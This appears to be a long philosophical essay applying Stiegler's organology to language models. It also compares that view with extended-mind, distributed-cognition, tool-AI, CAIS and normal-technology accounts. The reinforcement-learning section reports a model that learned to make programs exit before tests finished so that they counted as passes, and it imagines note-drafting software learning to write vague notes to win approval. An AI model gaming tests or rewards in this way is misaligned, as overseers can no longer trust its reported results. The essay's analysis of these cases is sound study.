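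Berry's 2018 talk *Infrasomatization, the Datanthropocene and the Negantropic University* argues that law, education and the media each used to have their own ways of reasoning, which kept them partly independent of one another. As the same computational methods spread through all of them, Berry expects a single way of reasoning to replace these. Society then becomes brittle, because a fault can spread across fields that once would have failed separately. Suppose a hospital, its insurer and the court that hears its malpractice cases all use the same language model to summarise documents. If the model tends to leave out a certain kind of symptom, the insurer and the court may repeat the hospital's omission instead of catching it.

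Infrastructure of this kind is arguably not new, since the alphabet also underlies law and education and influences what people can easily record. The term still identifies a real difference in who controls the underlying layer, because no company could alter the alphabet overnight. Berry's claim about brittleness is plausible, but he supports it with argument rather than cases, and common standards can also make faults easier to find and repair. He gives no evidence for his much stronger claim that these systems impair, or even destroy, the brain's capacity to notice that a computation has taken place.

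### When the organ is software

Lotka's point about speed applies to the hospital's note-drafting software even more strongly than it did to the tools of 1925. Someone had to build each new microscope and carry it to a laboratory, whereas a supplier can change the software on every ward in one night.

Lotka's point about inheritance applies only partly to software. A program doesn't wear out, and anyone who has a copy can make another. But a hospital that rents its software over the internet has no copy to hand on, and unlike someone who inherits a microscope, it loses the organ if the supplier withdraws the product.

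The hospital, however, is hiring an organ. Thousands of doctors can use the same model at once, whereas a microscope serves one doctor at a time. This changes Georgescu-Roegen's argument about scarcity. Copies of a program are nearly free, so people compete for the chips and electricity needed to run it, the data needed to build it, and permission to use it. His claim about material dependence still holds, since every drafted note uses some electricity and some time on a chip made from ore and sand, in a building the doctor never visits.

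The claim about ownership also holds, and software makes the problem worse. A mill owner could lock the weavers out, but he couldn't alter the looms from another country. A software supplier can do roughly that. The doctors may find one morning that the drafts have become shorter, though nobody asked them what a note should contain.

The energy such an organ uses, however, is a poor measure of its importance. Lotka warned against treating economic value as a form of energy. In his example of a vending machine, a coin triggers the release of a chocolate bar, and the machine's construction, not a law of physics, determines how much chocolate the coin brings. A doctor's click works in the same way. The amount of electricity used to draft a note tells us almost nothing about the note's price or what happens to a patient if it is wrong.

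Other parts of the theory are only analogies. Programs don't have offspring, and when the use of one follows an S-shaped curve, as the railways did, this shows only that its growth sped up and then reached some limit. Selection does happen, but buyers do it. If the hospital's managers choose software by its price and the minutes it saves, suppliers will compete on those, and the trainees' ability to summarise a case won't affect the choice unless somebody makes it a criterion. Lotka's worry about motives therefore doesn't depend on the biology.

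The exorganism is the loosest of these analogies. The cells of a body live and die with it, but employees can resign, work for two firms at once or go on strike. A court can also hold a director responsible for what a company did, whereas an organ can't be responsible for what a person did. Most importantly, what keeps a body alive is usually good for its parts, but a platform can prosper while it exhausts its couriers. Anyone who describes an exorganism as healthy therefore needs to specify whether they mean the company or the couriers.

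## Language models as stored collective memory

Stiegler was especially interested in artificial organs that hold memory, such as books and recordings. A language model looks like one of them because its developers train it on an enormous amount of text that other people wrote. Philosophers who apply his theory to language models often start from this resemblance. How close the resemblance is depends on what Stiegler meant by memory and which part of the model one looks at.

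### Hearing the same record twice

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, wondered how we can hear a melody when only one note sounds at a time. If each note left the mind as it ended, we would hear only separate sounds. He answered that we hold on to the notes that have just gone by as part of hearing the present one. This is *primary retention*. *Secondary retention* is memory in the everyday sense, such as recalling the tune the next morning. We also expect certain notes to come next, which Husserl called *protention*, so a wrong note surprises us.

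Stiegler extends this account with tertiary retention, which is memory kept in an object such as a gramophone record. *Too Soon / Too Late* (Ross, 2023) explains that someone who plays a record twice has two different experiences, though the sound is the same. The listener must therefore be selecting from what reaches her ears. The second time, she remembers the first hearing, so her secondary retentions guide what she retains as she listens. Before sound recording it was hard to be sure of this, because two performances are never quite alike.

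Stiegler concludes that tertiary retention conditions the other two, because much of what people remember comes from texts, scores and recordings. The example of the record supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that memory shapes perception, but memory would do so even if the listener had learned the tune from her grandmother's singing. Whether stored objects shape her perception depends on how much of her memory came from them. For most music listeners today, that is probably a great deal.

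### Where the memory is in a language model

To train a language model, developers collect a huge body of text, the corpus, and cut it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities with its *weights*, billions of numbers that start out random. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce

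$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights and each *w*ₜ is the token that came next in the corpus. The total falls when the model gives a higher probability to what a person wrote. To produce text, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

The training corpus is tertiary retention in the ordinary sense, like a library, but the finished model runs without it. Meta trained the smallest of its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which is 60 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. The model's eight billion weights fit into 16 gigabytes, so they can't contain most of the text word for word.

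Language models do contain some of their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages verbatim, including people's contact details. Mostly, though, the weights hold regularities, such as how a letter of complaint tends to continue, and nobody can read these by opening the file. In this respect the weights are more like a practised reader's habits than a book on a shelf, although they are stored in an artefact and anyone can copy them.

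The artist Grégory Chatonsky and the literary scholar Yves Citton use a new term, "quaternary retentions", in the title of their chapter in *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (edited by Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux, 2025). There is a case for a separate term because a language model, unlike a recording, can produce a sentence that nobody ever said.

Developers then train the model further. They typically have people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, then adjust the weights to favour the kind of answer that ranks high. This stage stores the raters' taste and the company's policy in the weights. Two models trained on the same corpus could therefore answer a medical question quite differently.

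A language model's output also becomes tertiary retention once somebody saves it. In the hospital that automates its notes, a note the model drafts goes into the patient's record, and a later model may train on it.

"Collective memory" describes the training corpus well and the weights after pretraining fairly well. It is misleading as a description of later training, because a single firm decides which answers to reward.

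### Whether stored memory can interpret

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that a written text gives the same answer whatever you ask it. Stiegler's version is that stored memory cannot interpret, so a person has to interpret it. This rests on a view he shared with Simondon, that people are special because they can break out of automatic behaviour, notably by interpreting and deciding (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, *Aux miroirs de l’Intelligence Artificielle*, 2026). Alombert says no one can automate either of these.

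In work from 1995, Stiegler called a person's memory an *idiotext*, which he described, in Ross's translation, as a memory "that is written at the same time that it is read". When someone hears a lecture, she makes sense of it with what she already remembers, so two people in the same room understand it differently. Making sense of the lecture also changes the listener's memory, whereas a book doesn't change as someone reads it.

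Unlike Plato's scroll, a language model answers questions, but Ross still thinks it has little or nothing in common with an idiotext. He argues that a model gives different answers to the same request because programmers built in chance, whereas a listener hears a record differently the second time without any such device. He also thinks that software receives only data that someone has already formatted for it, while what a person hears can revive a forgotten expectation and give it a new meaning.

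Other philosophers disagree. Ross reports that Catherine Malabou sees a creative dimension in machine learning, and that Yuk Hui thinks ChatGPT does more than match patterns, because a learning machine feeds its results back into its own decision-making model.

Ross is right that a model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, so it reads its long-term memory without writing to it. But his argument about chance doesn't work, because a model can answer the same question differently the second time, even with random sampling turned off, if the first exchange is still part of the conversation. It repeats itself only when the software has erased that exchange, and nobody can erase a listener's memory in this way.

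The plausibility of Stiegler's claim also depends on what "interpret" means. A model can tell from context whether "bank" means a riverside or a lender, which is interpretation in a modest sense. Stiegler meant something more demanding, in which interpreting changes a person and may change what they want. His claim is more plausible in that sense, but it is then a claim about desire, and a model's answers are poor evidence for or against it.

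### Alombert and Longo on probable text

In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, Alombert argues that writing moved memory outside the body and that language models now do the same with expression. Someone who writes a letter draws on her own past and imagines the person who will read it. Since no two people have the same experiences or desires, no two would write the same letter. A model instead calculates which words are most probable given what others have written. Alombert argues that this calculation eliminates unusual expressions because they are too rare in the data. She fears that cultures will become more uniform, since they change through such expressions.

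At the Collège de France, Alombert called the danger "computational unreason", in contrast to the "graphic reason" that alphabetic writing made possible. (She also expects people to lose the ability to express themselves, which is a question for experiments on users.)

The mathematician Giuseppe Longo reaches a similar conclusion from the way models generate text. His *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations* defines a language model as a probability distribution over existing sequences of characters. For example, "pizza" is more probable than "wood" after "Marie's favourite dish is". Software that always picked the most likely token would give the same answer to the same question every time, so developers have it pick at random, either from a fixed number of the most likely tokens (top-k sampling) or from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold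 (top-p sampling). Longo says they did this to create an illusion of creativity.

He compares the results to a hurricane, whose shape is unpredictable but not creative. When the text makes sense, it is because people wrote the sentences behind it. In his view, real novelty comes from living beings who have a history and take risks. A jazz singer takes a risk when she tries a variation in front of an audience. So did the astronomers who first described the planets from the Sun's point of view, a step they could not have derived from any data.

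Longo's definition is too narrow, because a model also gives probabilities to sentences that nobody has written. Developers also had a practical reason for adding randomness to text generation. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), who proposed top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that text built from the most likely choices is bland and repetitive.

This also complicates Alombert's argument. Suppose a model gives an unusual phrase a probability of one in a thousand. Software that samples from all the probabilities will use the phrase about once in a thousand times, whereas software that always takes the most likely option will never use it. So the randomness that Longo dismisses as a trick keeps rare expressions in circulation. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) also found that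 later training on human preferences made a model's answers much less varied. Alombert's worry about uniformity is therefore reasonable, but the uniformity comes partly from developers' choices and not from probability as such. That fits her broader view that the harm comes less from the technology than from how a few companies design and sell it.

One of Longo's claims has not held up. Citing a 2023 paper, he writes that language models can't produce proofs by contradiction, which assume the opposite of a claim and derive an absurdity. Models now write such proofs routinely, and in July 2025 a Google DeepMind system reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. Longo's distinction between recombining old ideas and inventing a new point of view may still be sound, but he gives no test for telling the two apart in a machine's work,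 and without one no result could refute the distinction.

### Krzykawski's broken cycle

Michał Krzykawski, a philosopher at the University of Silesia, is more concerned with how language circulates than with single texts. His abstract in Université Paris 8's *Critique de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2024) combines two older ideas. In the 1970s, the Polish psychiatrist Antoni Kępiński wrote of an *informational metabolism*, in which a living being exchanges signals with its surroundings much as it exchanges matter and energy. Marx thought that capitalist farming and the growth of cities had disturbed nature's metabolism, because food went to the cities and its nutrients didn't return to the fields. This is now known as the *metabolic rift*. Krzykawski hypothesizes that something comparable is happening to language, now that large language models essentially serve capital.

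Alombert and her interviewers also compare data to soil, which farmers can exhaust by working it too hard. Companies take text from Wikipedia, newspapers and books, and she complains that they pay nothing towards replacing it.

The comparison is imperfect because harvesting a crop removes nitrogen from the field, whereas copying Wikipedia takes nothing from it. But people might lose their reasons for writing more if readers stop visiting the sites or writers can no longer earn a living. Krzykawski's rift is therefore mainly an economic hypothesis. Researchers have been able to test a technical version, in which training on one model's text makes the next model worse.

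### Model collapse

The best-known demonstration is *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024). The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval masons produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In this process, which they called *model collapse*, rare content disappears first, and later the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

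A simple case shows why. Suppose someone measures the heights of *n* people, fits a bell curve to them, draws *n* new heights from the curve and fits another curve to those. If she measures the spread as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, then after *k* rounds its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2$$

With samples of a hundred people, half of the original variance is gone after 69 rounds. A small sample usually misses the very tall and the very short, and the next curve can't restore them.

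The language experiment also used a search method that favours likely text, which probably increased the narrowing. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pursued this point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a response to an earlier version of the work. They objected that old internet data remains available when a new model comes out, so they added each generation's text to the existing data instead of replacing it. In their simplest mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulates, each new batch is a smaller share of the whole, and the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation. Their experiments with text, images and molecules were consistent with this.

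*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), however, shows mathematically that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows. This collapse is milder than the one in the jackrabbit example, because the model stops improving but doesn't start producing gibberish. It would still matter to a company that spends billions on larger datasets.

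The most practical evidence comes from Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), who trained more than a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third machine-rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch did worse, and in some mixtures the results matched what collapse theory predicts. The study covered only one round of training on synthetic text, so it can't rule out slower damage over many rounds.

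IRI, Stiegler's former institute, based its 2025 theme on the *Nature* paper. Its *Rapport d'activités 2025* says that an AI trained on its own data evolves "entropically" towards gibberish. The report claims that the paper gives solid arguments for recognising human contribution as a decisive factor in preventing collapse. It adds that AI needs human creativity, though not necessarily the direct contact with the world that the computer scientist Yann LeCun recommends.

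The experiments support a weaker conclusion, that a chain of models needs information from outside the chain. For models of human language, that information has so far come mostly from people, and a model trained on no text written after 2024 would not reflect how people speak in 2030. But a tenth of the old data was enough to prevent most of the damage in the original experiment, so the results don't show that people have to keep contributing at the present rate. In some fields, the outside information needn't come from people. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that filtering out bad synthetic examples can prevent the loss, and a calculator can do the filtering when the task is arithmetic. The experiments also don't support IRI's remark about LeCun, since none of them compared human writing with data from cameras or other sensors.

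IRI also argues that contributors deserve fair payment. That may well be right, but the reason is fairness, which would apply even if collapse never happened, just as workers are owed wages even if their factory could run without them.

### Behaviour that training selects

All these accounts treat a language model mainly as a product of what people have written. That was a reasonable approximation for the first version of ChatGPT. It fits less well now that developers also train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The aim is to increase

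$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

where *x* is the task, *y* is the model's own attempt and *R* is its score. The earlier formula compared the model's predictions with the next word that a person wrote. This one contains no such word. A program that passes its tests gets a high score even if nobody has ever written one like it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, tried this in a fairly pure form in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a model that had learned from ordinary text and rewarded it for correct final answers in the required format, without showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70. It also began to write longer solutions and go back over its steps.

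One can still argue that reinforcement learning only brings out what the corpus had put there. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the originals solved more problems when both had a few hundred attempts. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. However, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions that the original model never reached, so the answer may depend on how long developers train a model and on what. The matter is clearer in Go, which Malabou uses as an example of machine creativity, because DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned in 2017 by playing against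 itself, with no human games in its training.

The tests and answer keys are stored memory as well, since people wrote them, but they record only what counts as success, and a model can meet that standard in a way those people never intended. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe a model that learned, during training on programming tasks, to make a program quit before all the tests had run, which the system then counted as a pass. The corpus surely contains examples of that trick, but the model came to use it often because it scored well, not because programmers often write it.

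Suppose the hospital's supplier trains its software by rewarding it whenever a doctor accepts a draft unchanged. The software might learn to write vague notes, since a doctor is less likely to correct a sentence that makes no definite claim. Someone who studied the old notes in the corpus would not have predicted this, because the doctors who wrote them weren't trying to win a busy reader's approval. To predict it, they would have needed to ask what the training rewarded, which is where an alignment researcher would have started.

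## How the theory differs from extended mind and distributed cognition

Two theories from English-speaking philosophy and cognitive science start from much the same observation as Stiegler did, that memory and thought depend on things outside the head. According to the *extended mind* thesis, objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. Researchers in *distributed cognition* study thinking in a whole working group, together with its instruments and procedures.

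### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, begin with Tetris, a video game in which the player turns falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head but about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to pick the button, and players often turn a shape on the screen just to see whether it would fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would presumably count it as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull. Their general rule, which philosophers call the *parity principle*, is that if a part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it went on in the head, it is part of the thinking.

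Their best-known example is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook in which he writes what he needs to know. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Saying that Otto only believes the address is in his notebook would add an unnecessary step to every explanation of his actions.

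Not everything a person can look up qualifies. The notebook counts because Otto rarely acts without checking it, can get at its contents easily, and trusts them automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this matters. In 1998 they thought the internet would usually fail these tests, except for someone unusually trusting and reliant on computers. (That description now fits a lot of people.)

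### Navigating a ship

*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the navigation team of a US Navy ship as a single computing system. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins became interested in the team's work in 1980, while aboard to study the ship's engineers, and later returned to sea to study navigation.

To find the ship's position near land, sailors on each side of the bridge sight landmarks and call out the bearings. Another sailor writes the bearings down, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is roughly where the lines cross. None of these people needs to know how to do the whole job, and surveyors did much of the work when they made the chart. The information passes openly between people and instruments, so an observer can follow it from the landmark to the chart, which nobody can do with a thought inside one person's head.

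Hutchins argues that a group can have abilities and failings that nobody could predict from its members. He simulated communities of small neural networks and found that more communication was not always better, because networks in close contact can settle on the same interpretation too early. This gives a little support to Berry's worry about a hospital, an insurer and a court all relying on one language model, though the simulated networks were far simpler than these institutions.

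### How much the three theories disagree

People often contrast the theories by saying that the extended mind thesis starts with a person who already has a mind and then adds things to it. This is partly right, since *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's later formula that "cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound". For Stiegler, as Baranzoni explains in *On Bodies and Organs*, there was no finished mind to extend, because people come to have an inner life by making things that hold memory.

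But the contrast is one of degree. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the brain may have evolved to rely on its surroundings, and that the brains of schoolchildren and trainees develop to fit the tools they learn with. Hutchins spends three chapters on how novices learn and teams change, and he comes close to Stiegler's view when he writes that people "create their cognitive powers by creating the environments in which they exercise those powers".

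Comparing Stiegler's claim with a third school, postphenomenology, makes it more precise. Postphenomenology, founded by the American philosopher Don Ihde, studies how particular technologies shape people's experience. Its central idea is *multistability*, the idea that the same object can become different things in different settings. A totem pole, for example, can be sacred in one place and a museum exhibit in another. Pavanini (2022), in *Multistability and Derrida's Différance*, points out that Stiegler also defines technology by what it does in its relation with people. Stiegler goes further because he thinks that people, too, exist only through this relation and always have. The postphenomenologist Peter-Paul Verbeek, by contrast, describes people merging with implants and drugs as a recent development.

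Pavanini thinks this lets Stiegler ask how a technology might take away people's ability to think as well as give it, though one could ask that without any theory of human origins.

The theories differ more clearly over how to interpret dependence. Clark and Chalmers observe that removing the external part of a thinking system lowers its performance, just as removing part of the brain would, and they take this as a reason to count the external part as part of the mind. A follower of Stiegler would ask whether the drop also shows that the person has lost something. A doctor may write worse notes without note-writing software simply because the software is good at the task. To find out whether she has lost any skill, we would have to compare her unaided notes now with those she wrote before the software arrived.

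### Recent arguments about language models

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, apply the extended mind thesis to a language model. They ask whether the model is like Otto, with a database as its notebook, whereas the usual question is whether a chatbot could be part of a person's mind. Their example is "Digital Andy", which they built to answer questions in Clark's manner. They cut 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into passages and stored them in the database. When someone asks a question, an app finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the question before sending it to an OpenAI model.

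They see two difficulties. One is that the model could answer some of the questions without the database when they told it to impersonate Clark, presumably because his work was in its training data. Otto has no such backup. To see whether this matters, they imagine an Inga who remembers the museum's address perfectly well but looks it up in a notebook anyway. They conclude that the notebook is still part of her thinking when she uses it, because it guides what she does. The other difficulty is that Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas the app starts every search for Digital Andy. Mainly for this reason they decide that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although a model that starts its own searches might be. (A footnote says that not all three agree about how much this matters, and that the view is the lead author's.)

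Smart and colleagues imagine Inga looking up an address in a notebook when she could have remembered it. For them, her ability to remember it makes no difference to the notebook's status. Stiegler's organology focuses on that ability, because Inga may lose it after a year of looking everything up.

Other philosophers have used the extended mind thesis to criticise AI. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, argue that generative AI may make students passive by doing their thinking for them. So someone can accept the thesis without welcoming every extension. But a teacher can't use the parity principle alone to decide which parts of the thinking students ought to do themselves, because that decision requires a view about what education is for.

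### Otto switches to a chatbot

Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with a chatbot that a company runs. He tells it everything he would have written down, it stores notes of what he says, and he asks it when he needs to know something.

By Clark and Chalmers's 1998 tests, much of what the chatbot stores would count as Otto's memory. He consults it constantly, trusts it, and can reach it as long as his phone has a signal and he pays the subscription. But if it adds that the museum closes early on Fridays, that is something he never accepted in the past. The notebook also contains one fixed sentence about the museum, whereas the chatbot composes a new answer each time. It might give a different street if Otto worded the question differently, so it is hard to say what he believes before he asks. Clark and Chalmers allow that some cases have no definite answer, and this may be one of them.

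It is also unclear which parts of the arrangement would belong to Otto's mind. The stored notes are the best candidate, but the answer Otto gets also depends on the model and on the data centre's cooling system. Biempica (2026), in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, complains that the theory still lacks a reliable way to separate parts of thinking from background conditions that merely affect it.

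The chatbot can contribute in ways a notebook can't. If Otto uses it to dictate a letter to his sister, it may finish a sentence with a thought he hadn't had but is happy to adopt. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coins the word "midtended" for such cases, which fall between creating something from one's own intention and extending one's thinking with an outside process. This is close to Stiegler's view, since the tool helps form the intention as well as carry it out.

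Suppose the company updates the model overnight, and in the morning it gives the museum's address as 51st Street. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto's who mistakenly wrote 51st Street in his notebook. They say he believes the museum is there, even though his brain is the same as Otto's. By that reasoning, the company may have changed one of Otto's beliefs while he slept. They leave open whether he would believe information planted by tampering, but they suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, deleting Otto's account would be more like injuring him than like cancelling a service. The extended mind thesis supports this complaint more directly than organology does, which is a strength of the thesis.

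A researcher in Hutchins's tradition would follow the address from a friend's remark to Otto's message, then to the stored note, the chatbot's answer and the walk across town. She would look for where a mistake could get in and who could catch it. Otto's daughter could once leaf through the notebook and correct a wrong street. Now she may need his password, and the chatbot could still misreport a note she had corrected. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* recommends a similar shift of attention in schools, from AI as a student's possession to how it changes who does which part of a task.

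A follower of Stiegler would look at how the users change over time and who controls the stored information. Otto's illness took his memory before the chatbot arrived, so he has less to lose than Inga, who might install the same app for convenience. His daughter may stop going over the day with him in the evenings because the chatbot does it. The company can raise the price, or train its next model on his notes if its terms allow. Baranzoni asks what AI is an extension of and what we lose in exchange, and she thinks we can't answer without also examining the very large platforms behind it. Hutchins had less reason to ask about ownership, because the same navy ran the ship and employed the crew.

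### Whether Otto should trust it

Defenders of the extended mind have a good reply to the objection that Otto could lose his external memory at any time, which is that Inga could lose her biological memory too. A surgeon might tamper with her brain, and she already loses access to her memory for a while when she sleeps or drinks too much. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the possibility of interference is not enough reason to deny that someone has a belief, as long as the information is usually there when it is needed.

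This answers a question about what Otto believes, but he also needs to know whether he should rely on the company. A surgeon who secretly altered Inga's memory would be committing a crime, whereas companies alter their chatbots as a normal part of business. Otto's automatic trust helps to make the chatbot part of his mind, but it also makes him easy to mislead. If he began to check the chatbot's answers against a map, there would be less reason to count it as part of his mind, but Stiegler would say he was learning to take care of it. I would side with Stiegler on what Otto ought to do, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot is part of his mind.

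### What organology could borrow

Much of the writing on general organology is based on other texts, and it would benefit most from Hutchins's methods. He recorded sailors talking to one another aboard ship and transcribed what they said. *Robust Embodied Navigation* describes how he later digitised his videos and analysed them again to study a question he had not begun with, which was how the team coped with disturbances. He hypothesised that the way navigators use their bodies helps to keep the work going.

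Researchers could do the same in the hospital that automates its notes. With the patients' consent, they would start recording some weeks before the software arrived and follow particular symptoms from the consultation to the record. They could then repeat this a year later. A day when the software failed might be the most informative, because they could see who could still write a good note, whom the others asked for help, and what the trainees did. The recordings would not show what the supplier is allowed to do with the hospital's data, so someone would also have to read the contract.

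## How the theory differs from tool AI, AI services and normal technology

Some English-language writers have also proposed thinking of AI as something other than an agent with goals. Holden Karnofsky wanted developers to build tools instead of agents. Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, while Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and their co-writers compare it to libraries and markets. These writers don't all reject the same claim about agents. Karnofsky's advice against building agents can be good even if everyone ignores it, but a forecast that agents won't matter much is wrong if they do.

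### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but doesn't try to get him to take them.

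*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system start with the same calculation. Given some data *D*, they look for the action *A* that would make a quantity *P* as large as possible:

$$A^*=\arg\max_{A}\ \mathbb{E}[P\mid A,D]$$

An agent then carries out the action, while a tool tells the user what the action is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions would also score well. Suppose someone asks for a way to prevent human suffering, and the system finds two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. A person who reads both will reject the first, but an agent may carry out whichever scores higher.

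An AI is a tool if it is designed to leave acting on its output to a person, whatever happens inside the system. A route planner can be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense even though it doesn't steer the car. Karnofsky recommended this design because he thought a very capable tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, classed the tool AI proposal as a kind of *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. The writer Gwern Branwen lists several problems with oracles in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An oracle's answers might steer people towards easy, useless questions, or lead them to change the world in ways that make it easier to predict. Someone with bad intentions can also use an oracle that works perfectly.

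Karnofsky's safeguard also depends on the user being able to judge a plan. Anyone can see that a route runs through a lake, but very few people could spot a comparable mistake in a plan for a new drug.

### The pressure to let tools act

Gwern's main argument is that tool AI wouldn't last even if it were safe, partly because agents have the economic advantage of not having to wait for a person. For example, a program that only recommends trades to a broker will lose to one that trades by itself within milliseconds.

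The other advantage of agents is in learning. Actions include deciding which data to look at, how long to think about a problem and when to consult a database. A system that learns to take these actions well will also give better answers, so even a customer who only wants answers has a reason to prefer an agent. A developer who sticks to tools would fall behind in both respects.

The history of language models mostly supports him. Developers turned chat models into AI agents with little extra work, so a rule against agents would have had to cover the software around the model as well as the model.

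Governments could still forbid what markets favour, as they do with many profitable products. But if Gwern is right, a few careful developers can't keep AI in tool form just by setting an example.

### Drexler's services

Drexler's alternative is to let AI systems act but keep each one's job small. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects that studies of superintelligence modelled AI on idealised human decision makers. He starts instead from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks they perform for people. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can increasingly do those too. AI then speeds up the improvement of AI without any single system rewriting itself.

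He calls the result *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS). It would include a service that develops new services when someone needs them, so the whole collection could become general without containing a general agent. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

The hospital that automates its notes might use one service to draft each note, another to compare it with the recording, and a third to look for patterns in the errors. Each service would stop when its job was done, and none would need a goal beyond that job.

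Drexler's scheme includes agents, which he describes as "a class of service-providing products" in a line quoted in *Comprehensive AI services*. In his view, people may buy agents, but AI progress doesn't depend on them. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, he called the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". Most of the description concerns the future, so non-agency is mainly a forecast here. He recommends keeping tasks bounded and dividing work among systems that can check one another.

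Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, though he had not anticipated anything like language models. His judgment is only partly convincing. Companies do sell AI as many products, but a single model often runs many of them, so the products are less separate than they look and may share the same faults. Drexler was also writing before AI agents became common products. Bounded services will not satisfy every customer, because some will want an open-ended agent, such as one that makes money by whatever means it can find.

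### Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They describe AI as a tool, predict that people can keep control of it while its effects spread over decades, and recommend treating it like other powerful technologies. They also call electricity normal, so they do not use the word to mean minor.

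"AI as Normal Technology" centers on the point that a new ability has no effect on society until people use it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide the process into invention, products, early adoption and adaptation, and each stage takes time. Factories got little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. More recently, hospitals used a tool from Epic, a medical software company, to predict sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It had learned to base its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

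Narayanan and Kapoor want most safeguards to be outside the model. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so it is better to improve the filters that scan incoming mail. They propose audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs to guard against misalignment. They also expect a system that follows orders too literally to fail in minor jobs before anyone gives it an important one. They recommend that governments pursue *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, over attempts to limit powerful AI to a small number of actors.

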